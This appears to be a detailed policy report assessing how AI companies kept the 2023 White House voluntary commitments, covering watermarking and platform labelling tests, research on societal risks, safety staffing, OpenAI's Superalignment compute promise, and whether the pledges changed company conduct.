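### How well the signatories mark their output

Signatories have done fairly well at the first step, marking their output. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) studied 50 image generators and found that only 19 (38%) marked their output in a form that software can read. But all five generators run by signatories did: ChatGPT, Adobe's Firefly, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Only nine of the 50 put a visible mark in the image, and five of those let users remove it. The commitment doesn't require a visible mark, so this is more a weakness in the commitment than a failure by the companies.

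Marks often disappeared when another firm built on a developer's model. The researchers found none in images from three Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, even though Stability AI marked images from DreamStudio. Those models came out before Stability AI signed the commitments, so the pledge probably didn't cover them. Images from newer models can also lack marks, because anyone who runs a model from published weights may be able to skip the watermarking step.

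The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported that a version of OpenAI's Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials, while the consumer app added both. The commitment covers Sora because it was a new system and OpenAI already had a way of marking content. OpenAI also said it embedded invisible marks in Sora videos, which may have been enough to keep the pledge if the developer version had them too.

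OpenAI seems to have closed the gap since. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made a Sora video through OpenAI's developer site, and the file had valid Content Credentials (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Files they made with Adobe, Google and Meta tools also had machine-readable marks. None of these tests included Apple's image tools, so Apple's zero from 2024 remains the latest evidence on the company.

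The record on checking tools is weaker. The commitment doesn't require these tools to be public, and there is a case for restricting access, because an attacker with a public detector can keep altering a file until the detector misses it. Young and colleagues call this an "oracle attack". In October 2025 OpenAI still reserved its detector for Sora's invisible marks for internal use. It opened a public tool for images in May 2026, and Meta released its own that summer.

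That August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen providers, five of them signatories (Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Seven of the thirteen appeared to have no dedicated tool. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images made with Muse Image, Meta's new generator. The detector verified all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters made an ordinary edit, cropping them to between a third and a half of their size, GDN Online reported. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal it detects. Siwei Lyu, who had not tested the tool, told Reuters that any change that weakens a watermark may make it less effective, according to the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image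 detector fails to identify some of its own* (2026).

This test is good evidence that at least one signatory's watermark is weaker than it should be, because companies promised "robust" mechanisms and people often crop images before sharing them. However, the sample was only forty images, and removing half of a picture is a severe crop.

### What happens after upload

Four tests in 2025 and 2026 checked the later steps. In each one, the testers posted AI-made files and looked for labels.

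| Test | What the testers posted | Where | Posts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with images or videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | Eight platforms | One |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
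| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools, in 59 uploads | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 (61%) |

The figures suggest progress, but the tests differed too much to measure it precisely. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. That jump is too large to be due to chance, and Meta may well have improved its detection. But the September test used a wider range of tools, and Indicator had found that the upload device also affected whether a post got a label.

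The September test is the most useful for telling whether the developer or the platform is responsible for a missing label, because the researchers checked each file for marks before posting it. Only the two files from Luma, a video and image generator, had no machine-readable mark. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%) and failed to label the other 18, even though the developer had marked the file.

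Some of these misses are hard to excuse. Instagram and X labelled both an image and a video from OpenAI. TikTok labelled neither, although both files had Content Credentials and TikTok says it looks for them. The researchers tested YouTube only with videos, and it didn't label the one from OpenAI. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, but a single file isn't enough to show that YouTube got worse. Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labelled.

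Platforms also remove marks. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped the Content Credentials from the video. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts they could and found that most of the original provenance data was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had generally survived. Platforms often strip metadata for legitimate reasons, such as saving bandwidth and protecting privacy. But when a user saves the stripped video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has less information about where it came from.

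Even a platform that recognises a mark may not tell its users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Other platforms put the label where few people will look. Only YouTube labelled The Washington Post's video, but users had to click to open the description containing the label, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. In a sample of 10,722 public posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, all the AI labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram.

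The upload tests probably overstate how well labelling works, because the testers left the marks in place. People who want to deceive others can remove them or choose a generator that adds none. To study real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues had three experienced annotators examine 500 from their sample. Among posts found with search terms such as "war", "police" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or manipulated content that a viewer could mistake for real. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

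The sample is small, and the annotators counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The result is still in line with earlier work. According to the researchers' summary, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the group AI Forensics, found labels on about half of the AI-made posts on TikTok and under a quarter of those on Instagram. In both studies, the people who posted the content added many of the labels themselves, and someone trying to deceive viewers is unlikely to do so.

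### Developers, platforms and the reach of the pledge

Most of the failures in these tests were by platforms, which commitment 5 barely covers. The commitment applies to content that a signatory's own systems create. It does not require a company to look for marks in what users upload, preserve those marks or display a label. The owners of TikTok, X, Pinterest and Snapchat also never signed the commitments.

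Some signatories do own platforms. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) names nine platforms that say they look for marks attached when content was generated. Six belong to signatories: Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Google owns YouTube, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Adobe owns Behance. These companies could fix much of the chain from generator to label on their own. Yet in October 2025 Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Both could still say they had kept the pledge as developers, but by leaving this content unlabeled on their platforms they were defeating the pledge's stated purpose, to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated".

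Meta also made its AI content harder for other platforms to label. In March 2026 Indicator found that Meta AI did not seem to attach Content Credentials to its images and videos, even though Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee. It used an IPTC metadata field instead. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By September TikTok could recognise at least one. The commitment lets each company choose its own mark, so Meta did not break it by using IPTC metadata. But that choice fits poorly with Meta's promise to work with other firms on a common framework.

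Google told The Washington Post that adoption of Content Credentials "will take time", and Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first audit but described labelling as a work in progress. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, replied in effect that platforms have the engineers to adopt the standard at once and lack only the will. Quinn has the better argument for files with their marks intact, since some platforms already label the same files that others miss. Finding AI-made content after someone has removed the marks is much harder, and a platform that guesses will sometimes label real footage as fake.

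Governments have since made parts of the pledge compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A California law that took effect on the same day requires large providers to offer a public detector. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but does not strictly require them. A California law signed in October 2025 will go further by requiring large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to make any information showing that content is AI-made "conspicuously available" to users.

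## Research on societal risks and socially useful AI

Commitment 7, on societal-risk research, and commitment 8, on society's greatest challenges, are the broadest of the eight and the only two that Heikkilä's 2024 review rated "very good". The review considered commitment 7 easy for rich AI laboratories. But Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen signatories on evidence up to the end of 2024, gave them an average of 55% for commitment 7 and only 35% for commitment 8.

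The magazine asked companies what they had been doing, and they had plenty to describe. The researchers looked for seven particular acts.

| Act | Commitment | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI safety research | 7 | 12 |
| Protecting children | 7 | 11 |
| Advancing privacy | 7 | 10 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 7 | 2 |
| Supporting research and development on society's greatest challenges | 8 | 9 |
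| Training students and workers | 8 | 8 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 8 | 0 |

Two of these acts lower the averages considerably. Commitment 7 would average 69% without the trust and safety point, and commitment 8 would average 53% without the point on citizens. The averages also depend on which companies are included. On commitment 7, the six that replied to Heikkilä averaged 75% and the other ten about 43%, so the two assessments disagree fairly little about the companies they both covered. They disagree more on commitment 8, where the same six averaged 50%.

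None of the study's indicators covers research on bias, although the heading of commitment 7 includes research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". Adobe lost the safety research point because its work was on fairness, which the researchers did not count as safety. Apple got the point for a paper on making language models less toxic. It is unclear why work on toxicity counts as research on societal risks but work on fairness does not.

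### What company researchers study

A count of published papers gives a better idea of how much attention companies pay to bias and other harms. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and from five AI developers that signed the commitments or belong to a company that did: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With the help of language models, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. They split credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

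The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety or reliability than the universities did, about 16% compared with 12%. But most of the companies' work in this area was about training models to behave as intended and testing them, usually before release. Strauss and colleagues report in their main text that research on ethics and bias is far more prominent at universities. The claim in their summary that it "now only receives attention from academic researchers" is probably too strong, since the main text doesn't go that far and their charts omit small numbers. Still, bias is one of the few subjects named in the heading of commitment 7, so companies that had made it a priority ought to have more papers on it.

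The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| All high-risk subjects searched | 67 of 1,527 (4%) | 217 of 3,578 (6%) |

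The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. The gap was smallest on errors, which paying customers notice. None of either group's papers on behaviour was about addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues may have undercounted, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words and they did not collect papers from Meta's own website. Companies may also study harms that arise when people use their products without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was holding research back from competitors. Unpublished research could fulfil commitment 7, which doesn't require publication, but it doesn't help anyone outside the company. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies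 have the best data on how people use their products but the least incentive to publish what goes wrong.

This narrowness extends across the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics published between 2020 and 2025. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, 0.8% drew on systems already in use, and almost 94% relied on automated measurements. These figures don't separate companies from universities. But the field produced nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, so researchers are still interested in bias and discrimination. Taken together, the two counts suggest that most of the people studying these subjects work outside the companies that promised to prioritise them.

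It is still hard to show that a company broke commitment 7, because sixty-seven papers more than satisfy the words "commit generally". But the papers are weak evidence that the companies prioritized these risks.

### Protecting children

Most of the eleven companies credited with protecting children earned the point by working with Thorn or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic earned it by reporting abuse material to the National Center, as US law already requires online services to do when they find it.

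Meta's point is the most awkward, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, because the company can't detect abuse images in end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read. But encryption also protects other users' privacy, which the same sentence of commitment 7 asks companies to advance. The commitment doesn't rank the two aims, so a company could defend either encrypting everything or encrypting nothing as keeping its word.

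The criterion for this point mainly covered sexual abuse material, but chatbots can harm children in other ways. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.AI, which did not sign the commitments, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots. A partnership with Thorn against abuse images does little about these risks. Some companies now treat such harms at least partly as a safety matter. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, published on 30 October 2026.

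### Trust and safety teams

Only Google and Inflection scored for empowering their trust and safety teams. The main evidence against the other companies' claims about staffing comes from a former Meta employee. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) told senators that his two old teams at Meta no longer existed and that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" in the previous two years.

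Meta's claims were about different staff. It said it had substantially expanded its privacy teams and had people building safety tools for outside developers. Harris's account and Meta's can both be true, since a company can close one team while expanding another. Both also fit Meta's scores, because the researchers gave it the point for privacy but not the one for trust and safety. Neither account shows who now does the work of the two teams Harris described.

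Harris's claim about the whole industry is harder to apply to the commitments. The two years he had in mind began about ten months before the first companies signed, so some of the cuts may have come before the commitments. He supported the claim with a late-2023 study of content moderation at social media companies by the campaign group Free Press, which is relevant to Meta and Google but not to Cohere or Nvidia. He was also campaigning for binding regulation and told the senators so. But he called the commitments "positive steps", though not enough, and attached Heikkilä's fairly complimentary review to his testimony.

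The researchers gave Google the point because its trust and safety team reviews products before launch. Harris also attached a *New York Times* article about Google's response to ChatGPT in December 2022, when the company's top lawyer told employees that approvals for new AI products would be fast-tracked in what he called a "green lane". Some staff resisted, and they reached a compromise that limited the first release. This happened seven months before Google signed the commitments and involved a different review body, so it doesn't prove the researchers wrong, but it shows why having a review process is poor evidence that the reviewers have power. An outsider would need to know whether they had ever delayed a product that executives badly wanted to launch.

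OpenAI lost the point, and one former employee's account fits that result. William Saunders, who spent three years there looking for mistakes in language models, told senators he resigned after the company cut back his team, according to Miller. He said he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about its most advanced systems.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a much more specific promise in July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments. It announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. The research clearly belongs under commitment 7, in which companies promised to advance AI safety research, although OpenAI's pledge was not itself one of the eight commitments.

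The team apparently never got that much. Kahn (2024) reported this in May 2024 in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work. Quartz, summarising his report, added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. It had disbanded the team a week earlier, after the team's co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

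Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. In a post quoted by The Blaze, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing resources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had "a lot more to do" and did not dispute the shortage.

Two years later, a *New Yorker* investigation found that the team had received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that Altman told the magazine OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

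The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in mid-2023, and the company was growing quickly. If its capacity had tripled by the time someone measured the team's share, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one, which is still less than a third of what OpenAI promised. The company could reply that it has until mid-2027 and that its other teams also work on alignment, but to make that case it would have to publish how much computing power those teams have used. On the available evidence, OpenAI very probably failed to give the team what it had promised, and closing the team within a year made the promise much harder to keep.

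Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person, had left.

OpenAI now uses a good deal of computing power for a different kind of safety work, monitoring current models rather than researching how to control future ones. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of the overhead from its new monitoring, which means that a job that used to need 100 units of computing power now needs about 120. The similarity to the percentage in OpenAI's 2023 promise is a coincidence and doesn't mean that the company has kept that promise.

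Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so they could not take the missing computing power into account. They gave OpenAI the safety research point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, though the company had published enough actual research to deserve the point anyway. Oddly, OpenAI's record looks good on commitment 7 partly because that commitment is so vague, and bad on the more ambitious promise because it contained a number.

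### Can a product be a public benefit?

Commitment 8 asks companies to support work on frontier AI that could help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. To earn the point, a company had to do more than provide money, for instance by sharing its models or working closely with researchers. The work also had to address a fundamental and widely recognised problem and aim at public benefit rather than commercial gain. The researchers who scored the companies added the condition about commercial gain themselves, because the text of the commitment doesn't mention it.

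| Company | Activity | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AI services for businesses working on drug development and energy use | No |
| Cohere | Aya, an initiative on multilingual AI | No |
| IBM | $30 million worth of technology and services for water management | Yes |
| Microsoft | AI for Health, a philanthropic programme for researchers | Yes |
| OpenAI | Work with Color Health to get cancer patients treated sooner | Yes |
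| Palantir | Partnership with Tree Energy Solutions on green energy, using Palantir's software | Yes |
| Scale AI | Partnership with the think tank CSIS on international security | Yes |

Amazon lost the point because it was selling a service. The principle is sensible, but the researchers don't seem to have applied it consistently. Palantir's partner is an energy company, and their explanation doesn't show that Palantir charged it less than usual. OpenAI's work with Color Health may well have been commercial too.

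Cohere's case was different because nobody accused it of chasing profit. The researchers called Aya "highly commendable" but thought that support for more languages was less fundamental than something like cancer treatment. People whose languages chatbots handle badly might consider it just as fundamental. The commitment's examples follow the words "such as", so other kinds of work can also count. If a think-tank partnership on international security can qualify, Aya seems to qualify too.

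The best argument for counting ordinary products is that patients can benefit from them whether or not a company makes a profit. Miller reports that the drug company Gilead was using Amazon's AI to design and analyse research studies. If this gets a medicine to patients a year earlier, they benefit as much as they would from a charitable project, and probably more than from a small one. Amazon's work also fits the wording of commitment 8, because a company that builds AI systems for drug research is supporting the development of systems that can help against disease.

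But if every useful sale counts, a company with enough customers in medicine or energy would have kept commitment 8 just by doing its normal business. It would be fairer to count a product only when the company gives something up to help with the public problem, for example by offering free access to scientists working on a disease that mostly affects poor countries, or by publishing a model that it could have sold. Microsoft's health programme would count. Google's project to map the human brain probably would too, because it may help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease but seems unlikely to earn much soon. Amazon's work for Gilead would not count, and neither would Anthropic's for Pfizer unless the company had offered special terms.

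Applying this rule requires information that companies rarely give. IBM's $30 million, for instance, was the value of technology and services rather than cash. If IBM valued them at customer prices, the programme may have cost it far less, because giving another organisation access to existing software costs little.

New products will make the line harder to draw. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, and labeled it a product on its safety news page. Commitment 8 mentions combating cyber threats, so the model arguably fits the text better than IBM's water projects do. How much the public benefits will depend on whether hospitals and small charities can get the model as easily as large companies can.

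OpenAI is also a special case because a non-profit foundation controls its business and has a legal duty to put its charitable mission first. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from late 2026, points out that all but two of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The page judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". The overlap means that nearly the same people decide what is good for the public and what is good for investors, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI puts profit first.

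### Training workers and informing citizens

Eight companies scored for training students and workers, and several set themselves large targets:

- Amazon planned to train 2 million people in AI skills by 2025.
- IBM planned to train 2 million by 2026, with a focus on underrepresented communities.
- Adobe planned to reach 30 million learners by 2030, teaching content creation and digital marketing as well as AI.

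All three deadlines fell after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, so the companies earned their points for plans and early courses rather than for results. The size of the targets is also weak evidence, because a trained learner might be someone who watched a ten-minute video or finished a three-month course. Completion rates, or the number of people who used the training to get a job, would be much better evidence that workers are prospering, in the commitment's words, "from the benefits of AI".

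The researchers did not give Anthropic, Apple, Cohere or Nvidia the point because their courses or training schemes were too specialised or not aimed at workers and the general public. This seems fair, since a course for software developers mainly helps a company find more people to build on its products.

The study's criterion for helping citizens understand AI was especially demanding, and the zeros that all sixteen companies got on it are harder to defend. Anthropic and Meta had each consulted members of the public about how AI should behave, which is different from teaching them about it. Microsoft had made a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, but the researchers considered this a one-off.

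The closest miss was the Societal Resilience Fund, which Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2024 with $2 million to improve AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. The researchers withheld OpenAI's point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. They didn't mention the fund when scoring Microsoft. A programme to teach voters about AI would almost certainly cover its limitations, and the companies had promised only to support such initiatives, not to cover every topic in each one. Both probably did enough to keep this part of commitment 8, although the fund was very small compared with the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in a single funding round that autumn.

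## Whether the commitments changed what companies did

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, more than three months before it signed the White House commitments, so the promise in commitment 4 can't have caused the launch. To find a commitment's counterfactual effect, an assessor has to compare what a company did with what it would have done without signing. This is different from checking whether the company kept its promises, because it could keep them all without changing what it does, or break half of them and still do more than it otherwise would have.

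A public promise might also affect a company without leading to a new programme, by making it act sooner or by stopping managers from cutting a safety team in a bad year. Outsiders would struggle to tell that a cut had been avoided.

### The case that companies were doing it anyway

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, reviewed the eight pledges in the week of the first signing. OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* reproduces his opening. He called getting "bitter rivals" to agree to anything a step forward, then asked whether pledges without the force of law were likely to change much. He thought the deal was largely symbolic, partly because many of the pledges described precautions the companies were already taking.

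Others also questioned that summer whether the commitments would change what companies did. The lawyers at Slaughter and May expected the companies to red-team their models before release with or without a pledge. Several companies already published some information about their models and withheld the rest, and the lawyers questioned whether the commitments would make them disclose more. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that "everything will continue on essentially as normal", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*. A year later, in Heikkilä's review, Rishi Bommasani still doubted that the commitments had caused the good practices she had found.

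*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged the pledges relatively easy to fulfil, except for watermarking. If that is right, watermarking is one of the better places to look for an effect of the commitments.

The companies' own statements give the sceptics only weak support. On signing day, OpenAI said in *Moving AI governance forward* that it would "continue to pilot and refine" its practices. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft described a programme it had been building for seven years, and Google later traced its work back to 2014. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to say it was responsible all along, so dated records are better evidence than words like "continue".

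### Before and after July 2023

Microsoft left the most useful records. Two days before the signing, Microsoft (2023) listed fourteen commitments of its own, with notes on what it was already doing. That autumn, it reported what it had done since in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Among the other documents, WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Opens Bing Chat Bug Bounty Program* (2023) describes a bounty from April 2023, and *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House* quotes Anthropic's signing-day statement about its plans.

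In the table, "earlier practice" means a company was doing the activity before it signed. "Already under way" means it had announced, planned or partly built something by then and finished it later. "New" means the activity started after the signing, whatever the reason.

| Area | Who and when | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Microsoft, 2018 | Set up its AI Red Team | Earlier practice |
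| Testing | Anthropic, July to September 2023 | Said its plans on red-teaming and "responsible scaling" were weeks away, then published a scaling policy | Already under way |
| Testing | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Agreed to let a US government institute test their models | New |
| Bounties | OpenAI, April 2023 | Launched a bounty for security flaws | Earlier practice |
| Bounties | Microsoft, April 2023 | Included Bing Chat in a bounty paying up to $15,000 | Earlier practice |
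| Bounties | Microsoft, October 2023 | Opened a dedicated AI bounty paying up to $15,000 | Already under way |
| Model cards | OpenAI, March 2023 | Published a system card for GPT-4 | Earlier practice |
| Public reports | Microsoft, May 2024 | Published the first of the annual reports it had promised in July 2023 | Already under way |
| Watermarks and provenance | Microsoft, May to October 2023 | Announced provenance data for AI images in May, and had it working in Bing Image Creator by October | Already under way |
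| Security | Microsoft, July 2023 | Said it would "continue" its access controls and its monitoring for internal threats | Earlier practice |
| Security | Microsoft, by October 2023 | Linked its process for secure software to its AI standard, as it had said in July it would | Already under way |
| Information sharing | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, July 2023 | Founded the Frontier Model Forum | Already under way |
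| Information sharing | Amazon and Meta, May 2024 | Joined the Forum | New |
| Safety research | Forum members, by October 2023 | Supported a shared AI Safety Fund | New |

Of the practices the companies committed to, testing has the longest history, so it is hard to credit the July 2023 commitments with starting it. Before Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, it had dozens of experts spend hundreds of hours looking for security and other risks, on top of earlier tests of GPT-4 itself. Microsoft later reported that its red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products since 2018.

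The October bounty was less new than it may look, since Bing Chat had been eligible for the same top reward since the spring. When Microsoft (2023) announced the programme, it credited "key investments and learnings over the last few months", including a research challenge and a new way of rating the severity of AI flaws, and did not mention the White House. The new programme probably covered more products and more kinds of flaw, but it seems Microsoft would have expanded the bounty without the commitments.

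At Microsoft, at least, watermarking is weaker evidence that the commitments changed what companies did than DeepLearning.AI's comment implies. The company had announced its provenance system at its developer conference in May, before making the pledge, and expected to finish the engineering by the end of the year. The pledge therefore didn't start the project, though it may have kept it on schedule.

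The July list also contains evidence about security that Wang and colleagues seem to have missed in their 2025 scoring study. They gave Microsoft no point for a programme to detect insider threats, yet Microsoft said its monitoring would include detecting insiders who took data without permission, and that it would "continue to investigate and respond to insider threats". This may fall short of the formal programme that commitment 3 requires, but it suggests that Microsoft was doing some of the required work before anyone signed.

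Microsoft's annual transparency report is the strongest candidate for an effect of the commitments, even though the company announced it two days before the signing. The report was one of the extra promises Microsoft made alongside the White House commitments. The company had not published such a report before, and the first came out ten months later. Microsoft also promised that if it trained new, highly capable models itself, independent outside experts would red-team them before release. The 2025 study found no clear public evidence of such testing, though Microsoft's own models may have been too small for the promise to apply.

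These examples can't be combined to estimate how much the commitments changed what companies did. They disproportionately concern Microsoft, which documented more, and provide no evidence about Inflection. The government testing agreements are new partly because the American institute that does the testing didn't exist in July 2023.

The signing date is also a poor way to separate what companies were already doing from what the commitments changed. Administration officials had worked out the terms with the companies beforehand, and Ee and O'Brien mention a meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of leading laboratories that May. A company that expected to sign in July might have started preparing in May or June. Some of what the table marks as "already under way" could therefore be an effect of the negotiations.

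### The Frontier Model Forum and a shared baseline

The Frontier Model Forum is the best example of this problem. Its four founders announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after the signing, which is far too little time to set up an industry body. Microsoft's list of 19 July already includes a joint promise with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI to work with the White House to "identify or establish a focused forum". The companies wanted it to recommend standards clear enough for outsiders to test against, and promised the White House a progress update at the end of the year. The Forum was therefore under way before the signing, but quite possibly because of the talks that led to it.

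Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the Forum's founding text, repeats wording from the White House commitments. One of its listed aims is to support applications for "early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats", which is copied word for word in commitment 8. Another uses the same commitment's phrase about the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of the technology. Either the Forum's founders copied the White House text or the same people helped write both. This is good evidence that the commitments shaped what the Forum said about itself, but weaker evidence that they shaped what it did.

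The Forum's founders also had a motive other than the commitments. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby", formed to help craft regulation. Companies facing new laws in Washington and Brussels might well have set up such a body even if they had made no pledge.

But rivals who meet to agree on common practices risk accusations of collusion, a problem the companies could not easily solve themselves. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease worries that antitrust law would limit cooperation on safety. If those worries had been holding companies back, the commitments removed a real obstacle, but no company seems to have said publicly that it had been held back by them.

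A shared promise can also change what each company is willing to do. If thorough testing delays a launch by a month, a company that tests alone falls a month behind its competitors, but it doesn't fall behind if they all test. This only works if each company believes the others are keeping their word, and the commitments gave them little way to check. The 2025 scores, which range from 13% to 83%, don't look like the result of a common minimum standard either, although a company could meet such a standard without publishing the evidence.

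The baseline also left out developers that had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how looser safety commitments can speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen the commitments further.

Critics disagreed about whether the companies or the government was in control. Denton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the companies were "calling the shots". In the same article, Charles Sauer of the Market Institute, a free-market group, saw "the government strong-arming these companies". If Sauer was right, the pledges must have required something the companies would not have chosen themselves, but he gave no example.

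### Use of the commitments in later policy

The commitments might have changed companies' conduct indirectly, by giving governments a draft to work from. On signing day, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. A year later, according to Transformer, Amazon vice president Shannon Kellogg said they had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and other governments. Both had an interest in making voluntary pledges look important.

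Later documents give mixed evidence of the commitments' influence. Biden's executive order built on them, but the White House was already developing it when the second group signed, so some order was coming anyway. The voluntary commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 overlap with the White House commitments more clearly in signatories than in content. Nine of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues list as signing in Seoul had also signed the White House text. However, the central promise in Seoul was to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. The White House text contains no such promise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

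*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required companies to adopt a safety framework and give it to regulators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in their reporting requirements. Governments therefore seem to have borrowed this part of later policy, one of the most important, more from the companies than from the 2023 commitments.

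The commitments could also have harmed safety through their influence on policy. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that they might turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought they would at best buy time for industry and lawmakers to agree on which rules needed the force of law. If the commitments eased the pressure on Congress and so kept it from requiring safety tests in 2024, they did more harm than good, even if every signatory tested a little more because of them. It is doubtful that Congress was ever close to requiring such tests. But any estimate of the commitments' effect has to include the laws that might have passed without them, as well as the programmes that companies might not have started.

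### Why the existing data cannot settle it

Wang and colleagues have by far the best data, but they looked at what companies had published by the end of 2024, and nobody had applied the same 30 questions in mid-2023. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a company that earned 20 points gained 15 of them after signing, or none.

All sixteen companies in the study had signed the commitments, so the only possible comparisons are among signatories. The early signatories differed from the later ones in much more than when they signed. The researchers suspected that the commitments fitted the early signatories' businesses better. The early group also included some of the richest companies in the world, with large research and legal staffs. These differences could have produced the same pattern even if the commitments changed nothing.

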